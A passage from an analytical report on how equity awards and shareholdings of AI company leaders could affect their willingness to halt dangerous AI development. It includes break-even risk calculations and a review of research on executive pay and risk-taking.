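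None of these targets is explicitly tied to AI, so Arm could reach them through phones or a general stock boom. However, investors are unlikely to value a chip designer at $1 trillion unless they expect heavy spending on AI hardware. A year-long halt by the largest AI developers could take up about two-fifths of the time between the September meeting and the first deadline. Haas could then lose the first quarter of his award, worth about $100 million, even if Arm's own conduct played no part.

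Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Muse AI models, chose stock options instead. In March 2026 it gave them to top executives for the first time since it went public in 2012, as Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) reported. The recipients include the chief technology officer, chief product officer and chief financial officer, who would advise Mark Zuckerberg on a halt. Zuckerberg, who could order one himself, received no options.

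Each executive received seven tranches of options with exercise prices from $1,116 to $3,727, compared with a share price of $671 in late April (Fortune, 2026). At the highest exercise price, the company would be worth $9.46 trillion. Equilar, a pay research firm, estimated that the options could be worth up to $625.6 million per executive (Fortune, 2026).

If the share price reaches a tranche's target by 14 February 2028, the options in that tranche vest early. If it does not, Analytics Insight's *Meta Offers Top Executives Stock Options Under $9 Trillion Valuation Plan* reports that they still vest in instalments until August 2030, provided the executive stays, and expire in March 2031. A safety halt therefore could not stop the options from vesting, but it could leave them worthless.

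Suppose a halt kept Meta's share price at $671 for a year. The shares would then have to rise by about 14% a year, instead of 11%, to pass the lowest exercise price before the options expired, and by about 56% a year, instead of 42%, to pass the highest. Passing the lowest price would remain plausible, but passing the highest would go from very unlikely to almost hopeless. A halt would therefore do the most damage to the options that were already the least likely to pay out.

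### The awards compared

Of these awards, only Broadcom's has a formula that counts AI sales, and only one, from SpaceX, counts computing capacity. Even at companies this dependent on AI, most boards let AI affect pay through total revenue or the share price.

Boards can also use their judgement to reward AI growth in annual bonuses without a published AI target. Broadcom did this for fiscal 2025, when it raised the bonus of Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip business, by a quarter after reviewing his individual performance. The achievements it cited included a 65% increase in AI revenue. The adjustment accounted for about $270,000 of his $1.35 million bonus, a trivial sum next to Tan's award.

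The table assumes that the company or its main customers halt the relevant AI work for a year and then resume where they left off.

| Award | Metric | Deadline | Maximum | Effect of a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Musk (computing) | 100 terawatts of compute a year in space; market value up to about $6.56 trillion | None reported | About 302 million shares, or $154 billion | Delay of up to a year; perhaps none if SpaceX keeps building |
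| SpaceX, Musk (Mars) | Colony of 1 million people; market value up to $7.5 trillion | None | 1 billion shares, or about $583 billion | Probably negligible |
| Broadcom, Tan | AI revenue in the best four quarters | End of fiscal 2030 | 1,831,563 shares, or over $616 million at September 2025 prices | No shares lost if the other quarters meet the company's forecast |
| Oracle, Magouyrk | Continued employment (80%); revenue metrics as well (20%) | May 2028 for the revenue metrics | Options worth $250 million at grant | Could lose the revenue-based fifth; the rest vests but may be worth less |
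| Alphabet, Pichai | Waymo and Wing unit values; relative shareholder return; continued employment | Various dates to 2029 | $686 million at grant-date values | Large only if Waymo stops late in the period or Alphabet's shares fall behind |
| Arm, Haas (as proposed) | Market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion | March 2029 for the first quarter of the award | 425,000 units, or about $800 million | Could miss the first deadline |
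| Meta, six executives | Share price above $1,116 to $3,727 | Options expire in March 2031 | Up to $625.6 million each | Options still vest, but the upper tranches are less likely to pay |

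## How much a leader would lose if AI development slowed

A short formula gives a leader's wealth exposure to a halt in dollars:

loss = (shares held × share price × percentage fall) + fall in the expected value of unearned awards

Company filings and a stock quote provide most of the numbers needed to estimate a leader's loss. The percentage fall in the share price has to be an assumption, because nobody knows how investors would respond to a serious halt.

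### Finding the inputs

A company lists its leaders' shares in the ownership table of its annual proxy statement or, if it has just gone public, its prospectus. Insiders at American companies must also report most trades within two business days on Form 4, which readers can use to update an older count. The table covers "beneficial" ownership, which broadly means any shares a person can vote or sell, plus any they could acquire within 60 days. That is too broad for measuring wealth, so readers also need the footnotes to work out what a leader owns.

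Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, is a good example. Nvidia's 2026 proxy statement lists 870.6 million shares for him as of 23 March, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B*. The shares are held by a living trust, two irrevocable trusts, several companies and a family foundation. Subtracting the foundation's 58.7 million shares, in which Huang and his wife have no financial interest, leaves 811.9 million. Whether to count the irrevocable trusts is less clear, because such trusts often benefit children or other relatives. The calculation below includes them, so it measures the family's exposure rather than Huang's alone.

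An estimate of how much a leader would lose should exclude shares already given to charity, even if the donor still votes them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, explains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. Shares that a founder has only promised to give away should be included, because the founder still owns them.

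Pledged shares, which serve as collateral for a personal loan, also stay in at full value. The loan makes the percentage loss larger. Someone with $10 billion of shares and a $2 billion loan has a net worth of $8 billion, so a 25% fall in the share price costs them $2.5 billion, or 31% of their net worth. (They may also face a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral or repayment.)

Losses on options that an executive can already exercise need to be calculated separately. If the share price is $100, exercising an option to buy at $60 would bring in $40. If the price falls to $75, it would bring in $15. The $25 loss is the same as on an ordinary share, but it is 62.5% of what the option would have brought in before the fall. An option to buy at $110 would bring in nothing at either price, so the loss by this simple method is zero, even though the option has become less likely ever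 to pay.

The proxy statement gives the number of shares in an unearned award and the conditions for earning them. The effect of a halt on the chance of meeting those conditions can only be guessed, so it helps to calculate the loss using several estimates.

The share price and share count used to value a leader's stake must both come from before a stock split or both from after it. Anthropic, for instance, split its common stock ten for one in September 2026, so multiplying a pre-split share count by the current price would understate a founder's stake by 90%.

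### Five leaders on one date

The table uses closing prices on 30 November 2026 and assumes that shares in each leader's company fall by 25%, which is close to what Nvidia's shareholders lost in November. This is not a forecast. A 10% fall would cost each person two-fifths as much.

| Leader | Value of company stock | Loss from a 25% fall | Estimated net worth | Loss as a share of net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
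| Elon Musk (SpaceX and Tesla) | Up to $890 billion | Up to $223 billion | $890 billion | Up to 25% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Up to $218 billion | Up to $55 billion | $218 billion | Up to 25% |
| Larry Ellison (Oracle) | About $125 billion | About $31 billion | $150 billion | About 21% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | $123.9 billion | $31.0 billion | $133 billion | 23% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | $25.3 billion | $6.3 billion | About $25.5 billion | About 25% |

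The losses cover only the first part of the formula. The net worths are Forbes estimates for 1 December, except for Amodei's. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reproduces the top ten and also includes Huang, in 14th place.

Huang's row applies the formula directly, multiplying 811.9 million shares by $152.55 per share. The share count dates from March but is probably still close. Protos, a news site that tallied insider sales at AI companies from May to October, found only $24.5 million of sales by Nvidia insiders other than director Mark Stevens.

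Amodei held 237,259,602 shares after Anthropic's public offering, according to Financial Express, and the closing price was $106.45. The ownership table does not give exercise prices for the roughly 2.2 million options included in that count, but leaving them out would reduce the stake by less than 1%. His net worth in the table is the stake plus the roughly $280 million, before tax and fees, that he received for shares he sold in the offering. Any other savings would make the percentage slightly smaller.

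Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and chairman, owns around 40% of the company. His stake in the table is estimated from Forbes' figures, which show that he lost $22 billion in November while Oracle's shares fell 15%. If the whole loss came from his Oracle shares, they were worth about $147 billion at the start of the month and $125 billion at the end. Rounding alone could put the month-end value anywhere from $117 billion to $133 billion, and the value of his other investments, which include a large interest in the media business, may also have changed.

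For Musk and Zuckerberg, the table treats the entire fortune as company stock, which gives an upper limit on their losses unless they have large debts. Zuckerberg's loss should be close to that limit, because nearly all his wealth is in Meta, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Musk's figure assumes that SpaceX and Tesla shares fall together. If SpaceX stopped training Grok for safety reasons, Tesla's shares might barely move, and he would lose less.

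The leaders would lose similar percentages of their wealth, though the dollar amounts vary enormously, as we should expect when people keep most of their money in one or two companies. Zuckerberg received none of Meta's new options but would lose about as large a fraction of his wealth as Musk would.

### What the unearned awards add

The second part of the formula is small for most leaders, though not for Musk, because of his Tesla award. A $100 million award, for example, would add at most 0.3% to Huang's loss.

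If Tesla's $87.75 billion accounting estimate of the award's value is still roughly right, a halt that cut the award's expected value by a third would cost Musk about $29 billion. A halt that made the award worthless would cost him the full $87.75 billion and bring his total loss to about $310 billion, almost three-quarters of it from shares he already owned.

Musk may think his chances are much better than the accountants do. Suppose he believed he had a 50% chance of earning all twelve tranches at a market value of $8.5 trillion, when they would be worth about $818 billion to him. If a halt reduced that chance to 40%, his expected payout would fall by $82 billion, still well below the $223 billion in the table. His SpaceX awards would add to the loss, but their conditions are so unlikely to be met that any estimate would be mostly guesswork.

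The trillion-dollar award, which gets most of the attention, is probably the smaller part of what Musk would lose in a slowdown. If Tesla's board removed every mention of robots and self-driving from the award, he would still have most of his financial reason to avoid a halt that investors disliked.

### The November 2026 sell-off

AI stocks fell sharply in November 2026, which gives us a way to check whether these numbers are the right size.

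| Company | What happened to the shares |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Fell 25% between 30 October and 30 November; at the low on 20 November, they were down 39% |
| Oracle | Fell 15% over the month; closed at about $102 on 20 November, the lowest since January 2024 |
| CoreWeave | In early November, closed 68% below their 2026 high |
| Anthropic | Fell 36% from a high of $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading, to a low of $73.85 on 25 November |

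For Huang, the formula gives a loss close to Forbes's estimate of $44 billion. Nvidia's share price fell by $52.09 over the month, and multiplying that by 811.9 million shares gives $42.3 billion. Including the foundation's shares raises the result to $45.3 billion, so the choice of which shares to count makes a fairly small difference.

Ellison's losses had been building for longer. Forbes estimated his fortune at $296.6 billion on 2 June and $137.7 billion on 22 November, a fall of more than half, according to Kommersant's *Forbes* (2026). *Oracle's Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that he lost $10.9 billion on 20 November alone, by Bloomberg's estimate. That one-day loss, which occurred without anyone ordering a halt, was about a third of his loss in the table.

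Musk ended the month $22 billion richer because SpaceX rose 2% and Tesla 3%. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) lists him as the biggest dollar gainer in the top ten. His fortune had been down to $816.9 billion on 25 November, so the choice of date changes the figure by more than $70 billion. More importantly, trouble for companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity did not do lasting damage to every AI-related fortune. The table applies the same 25% fall to all five leaders to make them easy to compare, but a real slowdown would affect them much less evenly.

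We can't infer from the sell-off how investors would respond to a safety halt, because too many other things were affecting the market. Democrats had swept the midterm elections, including in states opposed to new data centres, and investors feared that tighter regulation would slow construction, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). They also worried about financing. Nvidia was investing in companies that bought its chips, and Oracle had mounting debts and was spending more cash than it brought in. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reportedly planned to borrow at least another $4 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds*.

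Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia's shares then had their biggest one-day percentage gain in 23 years, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. Much of that gain disappeared over the next two days. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* links the renewed selling to proposed US tariffs on 14 trading partners, rising interest rates and doubts about whether data-centre spending would pay off. The US government had also just barred one of Nvidia's customers from buying advanced AI chips.

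Some of these events resemble parts of a halt. For example, fear that regulation would slow data-centre construction is fear that AI development would slow. But nobody can separate the effect of that fear from the effects of the month's other news well enough to say what percentage of Nvidia's fall it caused.

One company's trouble can also help its competitors. After Huang resigned, Nvidia fell about 10% in early trading on 12 November, while AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips, rose 2% and 1.4%. If one AI developer halted alone, investors might likewise move money to its rivals. If the whole industry halted, investors would have fewer AI companies to choose from, and each developer would be less likely to lose customers.

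### How investors reacted to real halts

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). He called such delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic would also move more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. The delay meets this report's definition of a halt, and Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

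Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced a delay in training its latest AI model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His stake gained about $3.5 billion that day.

This is a counterexample to the idea that a halt must make its leader poorer, but it is weak evidence of how the next halt would affect a leader's wealth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rumours could have attracted buyers, although the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. The shares were also already recovering, and by the close on 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement, they were 24% above their low of two days earlier. They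 kept rising and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

The timing of the gain within the day doesn't show what caused it either. The shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, so more than half the gain came later, when investors could have been reacting to other news or to the rising price itself.

To isolate an event's effect on a share price, economists usually estimate how the share normally moves with the market and subtract that movement from its actual return. They can more reasonably attribute the remainder, called the "abnormal" return, to the event. Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market.

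How much a leader would lose also depends on the type of halt. Anthropic delayed a model that did not yet exist and kept selling the ones it had. Investors could believe that a six-week delay would cost the company little, or even that better security would make a damaging incident less likely. They might expect larger losses from a halt that withdrew Claude from customers.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026, when it stopped training its most capable models, is even harder to interpret. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so any market reaction would have to appear in the share prices of suppliers such as Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave, which also respond to many other things. Those prices have moved more clearly after news about OpenAI's sales. In October, all three suppliers' shares fell after OpenAI clarified that its annual revenue was running at about $50 billion, rather than the widely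 reported $68 billion, according to UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data*.

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% on 4 December after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, although another report that day suggested that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). At the 30 November price, an 8% fall would cost Huang about $10 billion.

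These episodes suggest but do not prove that investors in the suppliers care mainly about whether AI developers can keep paying for computing power. Oracle is especially exposed because OpenAI accounts for about half of its $638 billion order book, according to an estimate by the credit-rating agency S&P. Ellison could therefore lose more from a long halt at OpenAI, which he cannot order or prevent, than from a safety decision at Oracle.

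### Selling shares reduces the exposure

A leader who sells company stock and invests the money elsewhere has less to lose from a later halt. Each $1 billion sold reduces the loss from a 25% fall in the stock by $250 million, provided the new investments don't fall as well.

Insiders sold heavily before the November slump. Protos counted $7.39 billion of insider sales from May to October 2026 at nine American companies, most of which supply chips, memory and other data-centre equipment or services. Only $179 million of that was for taxes. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, sold 360,000 shares for $169 million, or about $469 each. AMD closed at $404.40 in early November, so she avoided a loss of roughly $23 million by selling.

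The sales may have been suspiciously well timed, as Protos suggests, but insiders often schedule sales months in advance, and diversifying is a sensible reason to sell after a long rise in the price. The total also includes sales by directors and lower-ranking executives who could not order a halt. Stevens, the Nvidia director, has sold more than $1.3 billion of shares in 2026.

Even $7.39 billion is small compared with the stakes in the table. If the sellers had kept all those shares, a 25% fall would have cost them about $1.8 billion together, while the same fall would cost Huang $31 billion. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that its founders had each sold 3,378,378 shares at the offering price of $83. Amodei's sale was 1.4% of his holding.

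Insider-trading law also limits when a leader can reduce their exposure by selling shares. A chief executive who has privately decided on a halt that is likely to move the share price generally cannot sell before announcing it. Leaders who want to lose less from a future halt therefore have to sell before they know they will need one.

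## How equity pay could discourage a halt, and what studies find

A halt can cost leaders of AI companies billions of dollars, but so can continuing to work on a dangerous system, because the company's shares could become worthless if the system causes a disaster. Whether stock makes a leader less willing to stop depends on how the cost of the halt compares with the risk of that disaster.

### The break-even accident risk

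The sums below are illustrative and include only money. They leave out the leader's conscience and reputation, any criminal penalties, and the possibility that the accident would hurt the leader too.

Suppose a leader owns $20 billion of stock, and a halt would cut the share price by 20% but remove the danger. If the leader carries on, there is a probability p of an accident that wipes out the company. Otherwise the share price stays where it is. Halting leaves the leader with $16 billion, while carrying on leaves $20 billion × (1 − p) on average. In billions of dollars, halting pays if:

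16 > 20(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 20%. A leader who put the risk of destroying the company at 10%, which is alarmingly high, would still give up $2 billion of expected wealth by halting.

The threshold would also be 20% for someone with $20,000 of stock, so on this measure a founder has the same reason to halt as any other shareholder. A bigger stake raises both the amount the holder could lose by halting and the amount they could lose by not halting. A chief executive with a salary and no shares might lose a few million dollars if the company collapsed, whereas this leader would lose $20 billion. The best safety argument for plain stock is that it makes the leader bear part of the loss from an accident that ends the company.

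Now suppose the leader also has an unearned award worth $30 billion. The chance of earning it is 40% if work continues and 20% after a halt, and an accident would make it worthless. Its expected value is $12 billion without a halt and $6 billion with one, so halting pays if:

22 > 32(1 − p)

The break-even risk rises to about 31%, because the halt costs the leader 50% of the award's expected value but only 20% of the stock's. The 31% is the average of those two percentages, weighted by the value of each holding.

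It follows that an award can also lower the threshold. If this one had no deadline, a halt might reduce the chance of earning it only from 40% to 38%. The leader would then have $32 billion to lose in an accident and would give up only $4.6 billion by halting, so the threshold would be about 14%, lower than for stock alone. The size of an award therefore matters less than its deadlines and milestones, which determine how much a delay costs. (Terms that excused a halt would have a similar effect to removing the deadline.)

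Options can raise the threshold further, because they lose a larger proportion of their value than shares do when the price falls. Under the table's assumptions, a halt would cut the share price from $100 to $80 and the leader would have to exercise any options at once. A leader with options to buy at $90 would then do better financially by carrying on at any risk short of certainty. But an option with years left would keep some value after a halt.

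| What the leader holds | Value after a halt | Value without a halt or an accident | A halt pays if the accident risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of stock | $16 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| The stock, plus a $30 billion award that a halt makes half as likely | $22 billion | $32 billion | 31% |
| The stock, plus the same award with no deadline | $27.4 billion | $32 billion | 14% |
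| Options to buy at $50 | $30 each | $50 each | 40% |
| Options to buy at $90 | Nothing | $10 each | No risk is high enough |

### How the assumptions change the answer

The 20% figure assumes that a halt removes the whole risk. If it removed only half, perhaps because a rival could still cause the same disaster, the threshold for plain stock would be 33%.

It also assumes that the leader still holds all the shares when the accident happens. A leader who planned to sell half of them first would halt only if the risk were above 40%, since an accident could destroy only half the stake. Requiring the leader to keep shares for longer reduces this problem.

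Dislike of risk would instead make the leader more willing to halt. Suppose the leader has another $1 billion outside the company and values each doubling of wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. Losing almost everything would then be far worse than losing a fifth, and the threshold would drop to about 7%. It could be zero if investors welcomed the halt and the share price rose.

All these arguments about what the leader should do assume that p is known, but the leader has to estimate it, probably from internal test results and the opinions of staff who disagree. A leader who believes the risk is 2% when it is really 30% will continue in every row of the table.

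### Harm to people outside the company

The leader's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders beyond the value of the company. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion, the leader owns a tenth of it, and an accident would destroy it and do $1 trillion of damage to other people. A halt would cost shareholders $40 billion in total, and an accident would cost everyone $1.2 trillion, so a halt is worth it for society if the risk of an accident is above 3.3%. The leader's threshold is still 20%, or 31% with the award, and it would be the same if the damage to others were $10 trillion.

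The gap is wider for accidents that the company would survive. If an accident would harm many people but cut the share price by only 15%, a halt that cut the price by 20% would not be justified on share price alone, even if the accident were certain. Lawsuits and fines can make the company pay for some of the harm, but they cannot take more than the company has. Giving the leader more stock doesn't solve this, because it ties the leader more closely to the shareholders, whose losses have the same limit.

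### Do options make executives take more risk?

Companies that pay executives in options tend to take more risk, but the reason is disputed. Boards of risky companies may choose to pay in options, in which case the risk would explain the pay. To show that pay changes behaviour, researchers need variation in pay or risk that the company did not choose.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, used statistical methods to separate the effect of pay on risk-taking from the effect of risk-taking on pay. They found that chief executives with a higher vega, meaning those who gained more from volatility, ran companies with relatively more research spending, less investment in property and equipment, a narrower range of businesses and more debt. They also found that riskier policies led to pay with a higher vega. Their method assumes that a company's business environment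 does not affect which projects it chooses, which Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, consider arbitrary, so it is reasonable to treat the result as suggestive. The result is also hard to apply to AI developers, because they spend enormous sums on both research and data centres.

A change in accounting rules offered a cleaner test of whether options cause executives to take risks. Until December 2005, American companies could usually grant options without recording any expense. When the new rule made them record the options' fair value as an expense, they cut options by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. The companies facing the largest new charges cut the most. If options had been causing executives to take risks, these companies should have become more cautious. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial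 Incentives for Risk Taking*, found little evidence of greater caution in the companies' investments, financing or overall share riskiness.

This is a serious problem for the idea that options cause risk-taking, though Gormley and colleagues raise two objections to this evidence. Companies had debated the rule for years, and more than a hundred had voluntarily adopted its approach as early as 2002. The rule also applied to every company at about the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Evidence from a single industry supports the idea that options cause risk-taking. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2016) found that oil and gas companies that had paid in options did more hedging, which protects against price changes, after the rule took effect.

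Companies also replaced many of the lost options with restricted stock and bonuses. According to Hayes and colleagues, delta, the executives' exposure to the share price itself, changed only modestly. Delta may matter more for a decision to halt, because a leader who moves from options to restricted stock still loses money when the price falls.

### What executives did when a hazard came to light

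Gormley and colleagues avoided the problem of changing pay by studying a sudden change in risk. Every few years the US government publishes a list of substances known or expected to cause cancer. When it adds a chemical that a company's workers have already been handling, the company unexpectedly faces possible lawsuits and new regulation. The study compared 143 companies affected by new listings in five different years between 1985 and 2004 with 341 unaffected companies in similar industries.

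Executives dislike risk to their own wealth, so most would want to make the company safer after such a shock. But lower volatility makes options less valuable, so an executive with a lot of them has less to gain from a safer company. If pay affects this decision, executives with a high vega should reduce risk less.

The average affected company's stock variance, a measure of how widely its returns swing, rose by about 0.10, nearly half the usual level. It rose by a further 0.05 for every standard deviation of extra vega before the shock. High-vega executives built up less cash and cut research less. They were also 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a company in a different line of business. By contrast, executives with a higher delta, meaning more at stake in the share price, reduced debt more and saved more cash.

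The study's evidence for causation is fairly strong because the executives' pay was already set when the government listed the chemicals. But the study cannot rule out that companies with high-vega pay also attract people who are comfortable with risk. The researchers also identified exposure by industry, so some companies counted as affected may never have used the chemical, which would probably make the measured effects too small.

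The study and the AI case both involve a newly recognised danger, but the study measured how executives protected the company's finances, which they can do without protecting anyone's health. Gormley and Matsa found in *Growing out of trouble* that companies facing this liability tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. Their share prices fell when they announced these purchases, which seemed to serve managers who wanted to reduce their own exposure to risk. An AI leader worried about a disaster could likewise buy insurance or a profitable software company and keep training the dangerous model.

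In response to the new hazard, the boards reduced the delta and vega of new pay almost immediately, but the executives still held their old shares and options. The fall in their total delta took four years to become statistically significant, and the fall in total vega took six. If AI follows the same pattern and a board discovers a danger in 2028, its company leader's incentives will still come largely from awards granted years earlier.

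### Caution about what?

In these studies, "risk" means variation in a company's results or share price. *Swinging for the fences* (Sanders and Hambrick, 2007) found that chief executives with many options invested more and produced more extreme results, with big losses more common than big gains. That suggests options encourage gambles, but a plan can be a sound bet for shareholders and dangerous to everyone else, or the reverse.

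Options can also discourage risk-taking, because they expose executives to falls in the share price, and an executive whose options have become very valuable has a lot to lose. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* reports a study in which large paper gains led chief executives to take much less risk.

It is not obvious whether halting or continuing is the more cautious choice. Halting brings a nearly certain loss, while continuing brings a small or uncertain chance of a much larger one, and a leader who wants to protect a fortune could reasonably fear either. So although the research on options shows that the form of pay can affect decisions, we can't assume that its findings about risk apply directly to unsafe AI.

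### Vesting dates and investment

Executives have more reason to care about the current share price around the time their shares vest, because they often sell some of them then. Boards usually set vesting dates years in advance. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used this timing to test whether pay changes real decisions. Using 26,724 quarterly observations of American chief executives, with pay data from 2006 to 2010, they compared quarters in which a lot of equity vested with other quarters at the same company.

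When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter. Growth in research and capital spending slowed by 0.2% of the company's assets a year, which was about $1.8 million at a company of median size and 11% of the average rate of investment. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shortly afterwards.

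The case for causation depends on the vesting dates. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) argues that because the dates come from grants made several years earlier, current business conditions probably don't explain both the vesting and the cuts. Boards could have timed vesting for periods when the company would have few good investments, but they would have had to predict individual quarters years ahead, and the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only grants at least two years old. Executives may instead have been cutting waste. The researchers found no improvement in costs or sales growth to suggest a wider drive for efficiency, but they could not observe directly whether the cancelled projects were good ones.

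Of the studies covered here, this one gives the best evidence that the timing of pay causes chief executives to change what their companies do. Its implications for a halt are less clear. The executives in the study cut long-term spending because that spending reduced current profits. A halt can also reduce spending, so vesting might make a halt more attractive at a company that investors judged by this year's earnings. But investors in AI companies seem to care much more about growth, which would give a leader with shares about to vest a reason to delay a halt until after selling them.

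Such a delay might affect only the announcement. Edmans and colleagues mention related research showing that chief executives moved news into months when their equity vested and away from the months on either side. Keeping a serious safety problem secret this way would carry legal risk, but a leader has some freedom over when to turn an internal concern into a formal decision.

The sums were also small. An average of $785,000 of equity vested per quarter, while the executives held about $5.7 million in unvested equity, which would lose value if they damaged the company. AI leaders have thousands of times as much at stake, and the study gives no reason to assume its effects would grow in proportion. Many founders also own most of their shares outright and have no vesting date to wait for.

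### Recalls of dangerous products

A product recall is the closest well-studied equivalent of a halt, because the company gives up sales and admits a fault to protect its customers. In the United States, executives usually decide whether and when to recall a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidelines but relies on companies to act.

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,144 recalls by 50 listed medical device companies from 2002 to 2015. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a 2% increase in the chief executive's ownership stake (presumably two percentage points) was associated with a 26-day delay in starting the recall.

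Waiting also hurt shareholders on average. An extra three weeks of delay nearly doubled the fall in the share price after a recall, and the effect was concentrated in the most serious cases. This is hard to reconcile with the break-even calculation, in which owning more stock makes people better at protecting the company's value. Executives with large stakes appear to have waited even though waiting was expensive. They may have hoped the problem would turn out to be minor, or found it hard to accept a definite loss today to avoid a bigger one later.

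None of this establishes that stock ownership caused the delays. Chief executives with large stakes may run different kinds of companies, such as smaller ones with fewer staff to investigate complaints. The link between delay and the share price is also uncertain, since a complicated defect could both take longer to investigate and worry investors more.

Even so, the study is more relevant to AI than the research on debt and acquisitions, because it measures how long leaders took to act on a known danger. An AI halt would probably be harder to order than a recall, for two reasons. The device makers were dealing with a defect in a product that patients were already using, and often had reports of what had gone wrong, whereas an AI leader might have to stop training a model because of worrying test results, even though it had never harmed anyone. A recall also usually affects one product, while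 halting a leading model could affect most of a company's revenue. The 26-day figure is too specific to these companies to predict how long an AI founder with a 15% stake would wait.

Stock options may make a company more likely to need a product recall. *Throwing caution to the wind*, by Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, covered 386 chief executives of FDA-regulated companies from 2004 to 2011, as described by Gilroy (2015). When options made up a larger share of a chief executive's pay over two years, the company was more likely to have a recall in the following year. The researchers argue that options encourage executives to favour speed over thoroughness, which leads to more mistakes in designing and making products. The link was strongest among new chief executives.

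The study covered food, drink and medical device companies and counted the two more serious classes of recall, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that conceals its defects will have fewer recalls than one that looks for problems and reports them. The study is also correlational, so it can't rule out that boards that want rapid growth both pay in options and push for faster launches.

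Founders were "more or less immune" to the effect of options, possibly because they care more about protecting the companies they created than about a large payout. This matters for AI because founders run several of the leading companies. But the finding is about options and the number of recalls, so it does not show whether a founder with billions in ordinary shares would be slow to stop selling a dangerous product. The researchers also did not study restricted stock. Adam Wowak, the lead author, suggested that restricted stock might give executives a more balanced view of risk because they lose money when a gamble fails.

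There is little newer research on the subject, and none of the studies here covers AI companies. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) continues the work on options and recalls, but it examines how chief executives manage the company's image during a recall.

### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Milestone awards have cut-offs, and a leader who is slightly short of one has more reason to rush than a leader who is well past it. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found a similar pattern in workplace injury rates, which were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. Heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending seemed to be part of the reason.

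In a survey cited by Edmans and colleagues, 80% of executives said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

The injury study did not test stock awards, and a company that barely meets its forecasts may differ from others in ways that also affect safety. The idea that applies best to stock awards is that pressure peaks near a threshold. A company close to a robotaxi or revenue milestone might shorten its safety tests rather than refuse a halt outright, and its leader would then never see the evidence that would have justified stopping.

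### Bank chief executives before the 2008 crisis

Banks are a useful comparison because their failures, like those of a powerful AI system, can do far more damage to outsiders than to shareholders. If large shareholdings made leaders careful, banks whose chief executives owned a lot of stock should have come through the financial crisis better.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks performed better when their chief executives' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders'. By some measures, those banks performed worse. Banks that relied more heavily on options did not do worse, so options don't appear to explain the poor performance. The study compares banks that differed in many ways, so it can't show that aligned incentives caused the bad results.

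The chief executives also did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, and lost a great deal of money as a result. This is hard to explain if they knew how much danger their banks were in. More likely, they underestimated the risk or thought it was worth taking for shareholders. If they underestimated it, even an enormous personal stake would not have helped, because they would have had no reason to think a halt was necessary.

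## Whether pay moves founders who are already billionaires

Most of the studies so far concern hired executives, who may have much of their wealth tied to a single award. A founder worth $200 billion could lose half of it and still afford almost anything one person could want, so even a loss that large may have little effect on their decisions.

### Why another billion may not matter

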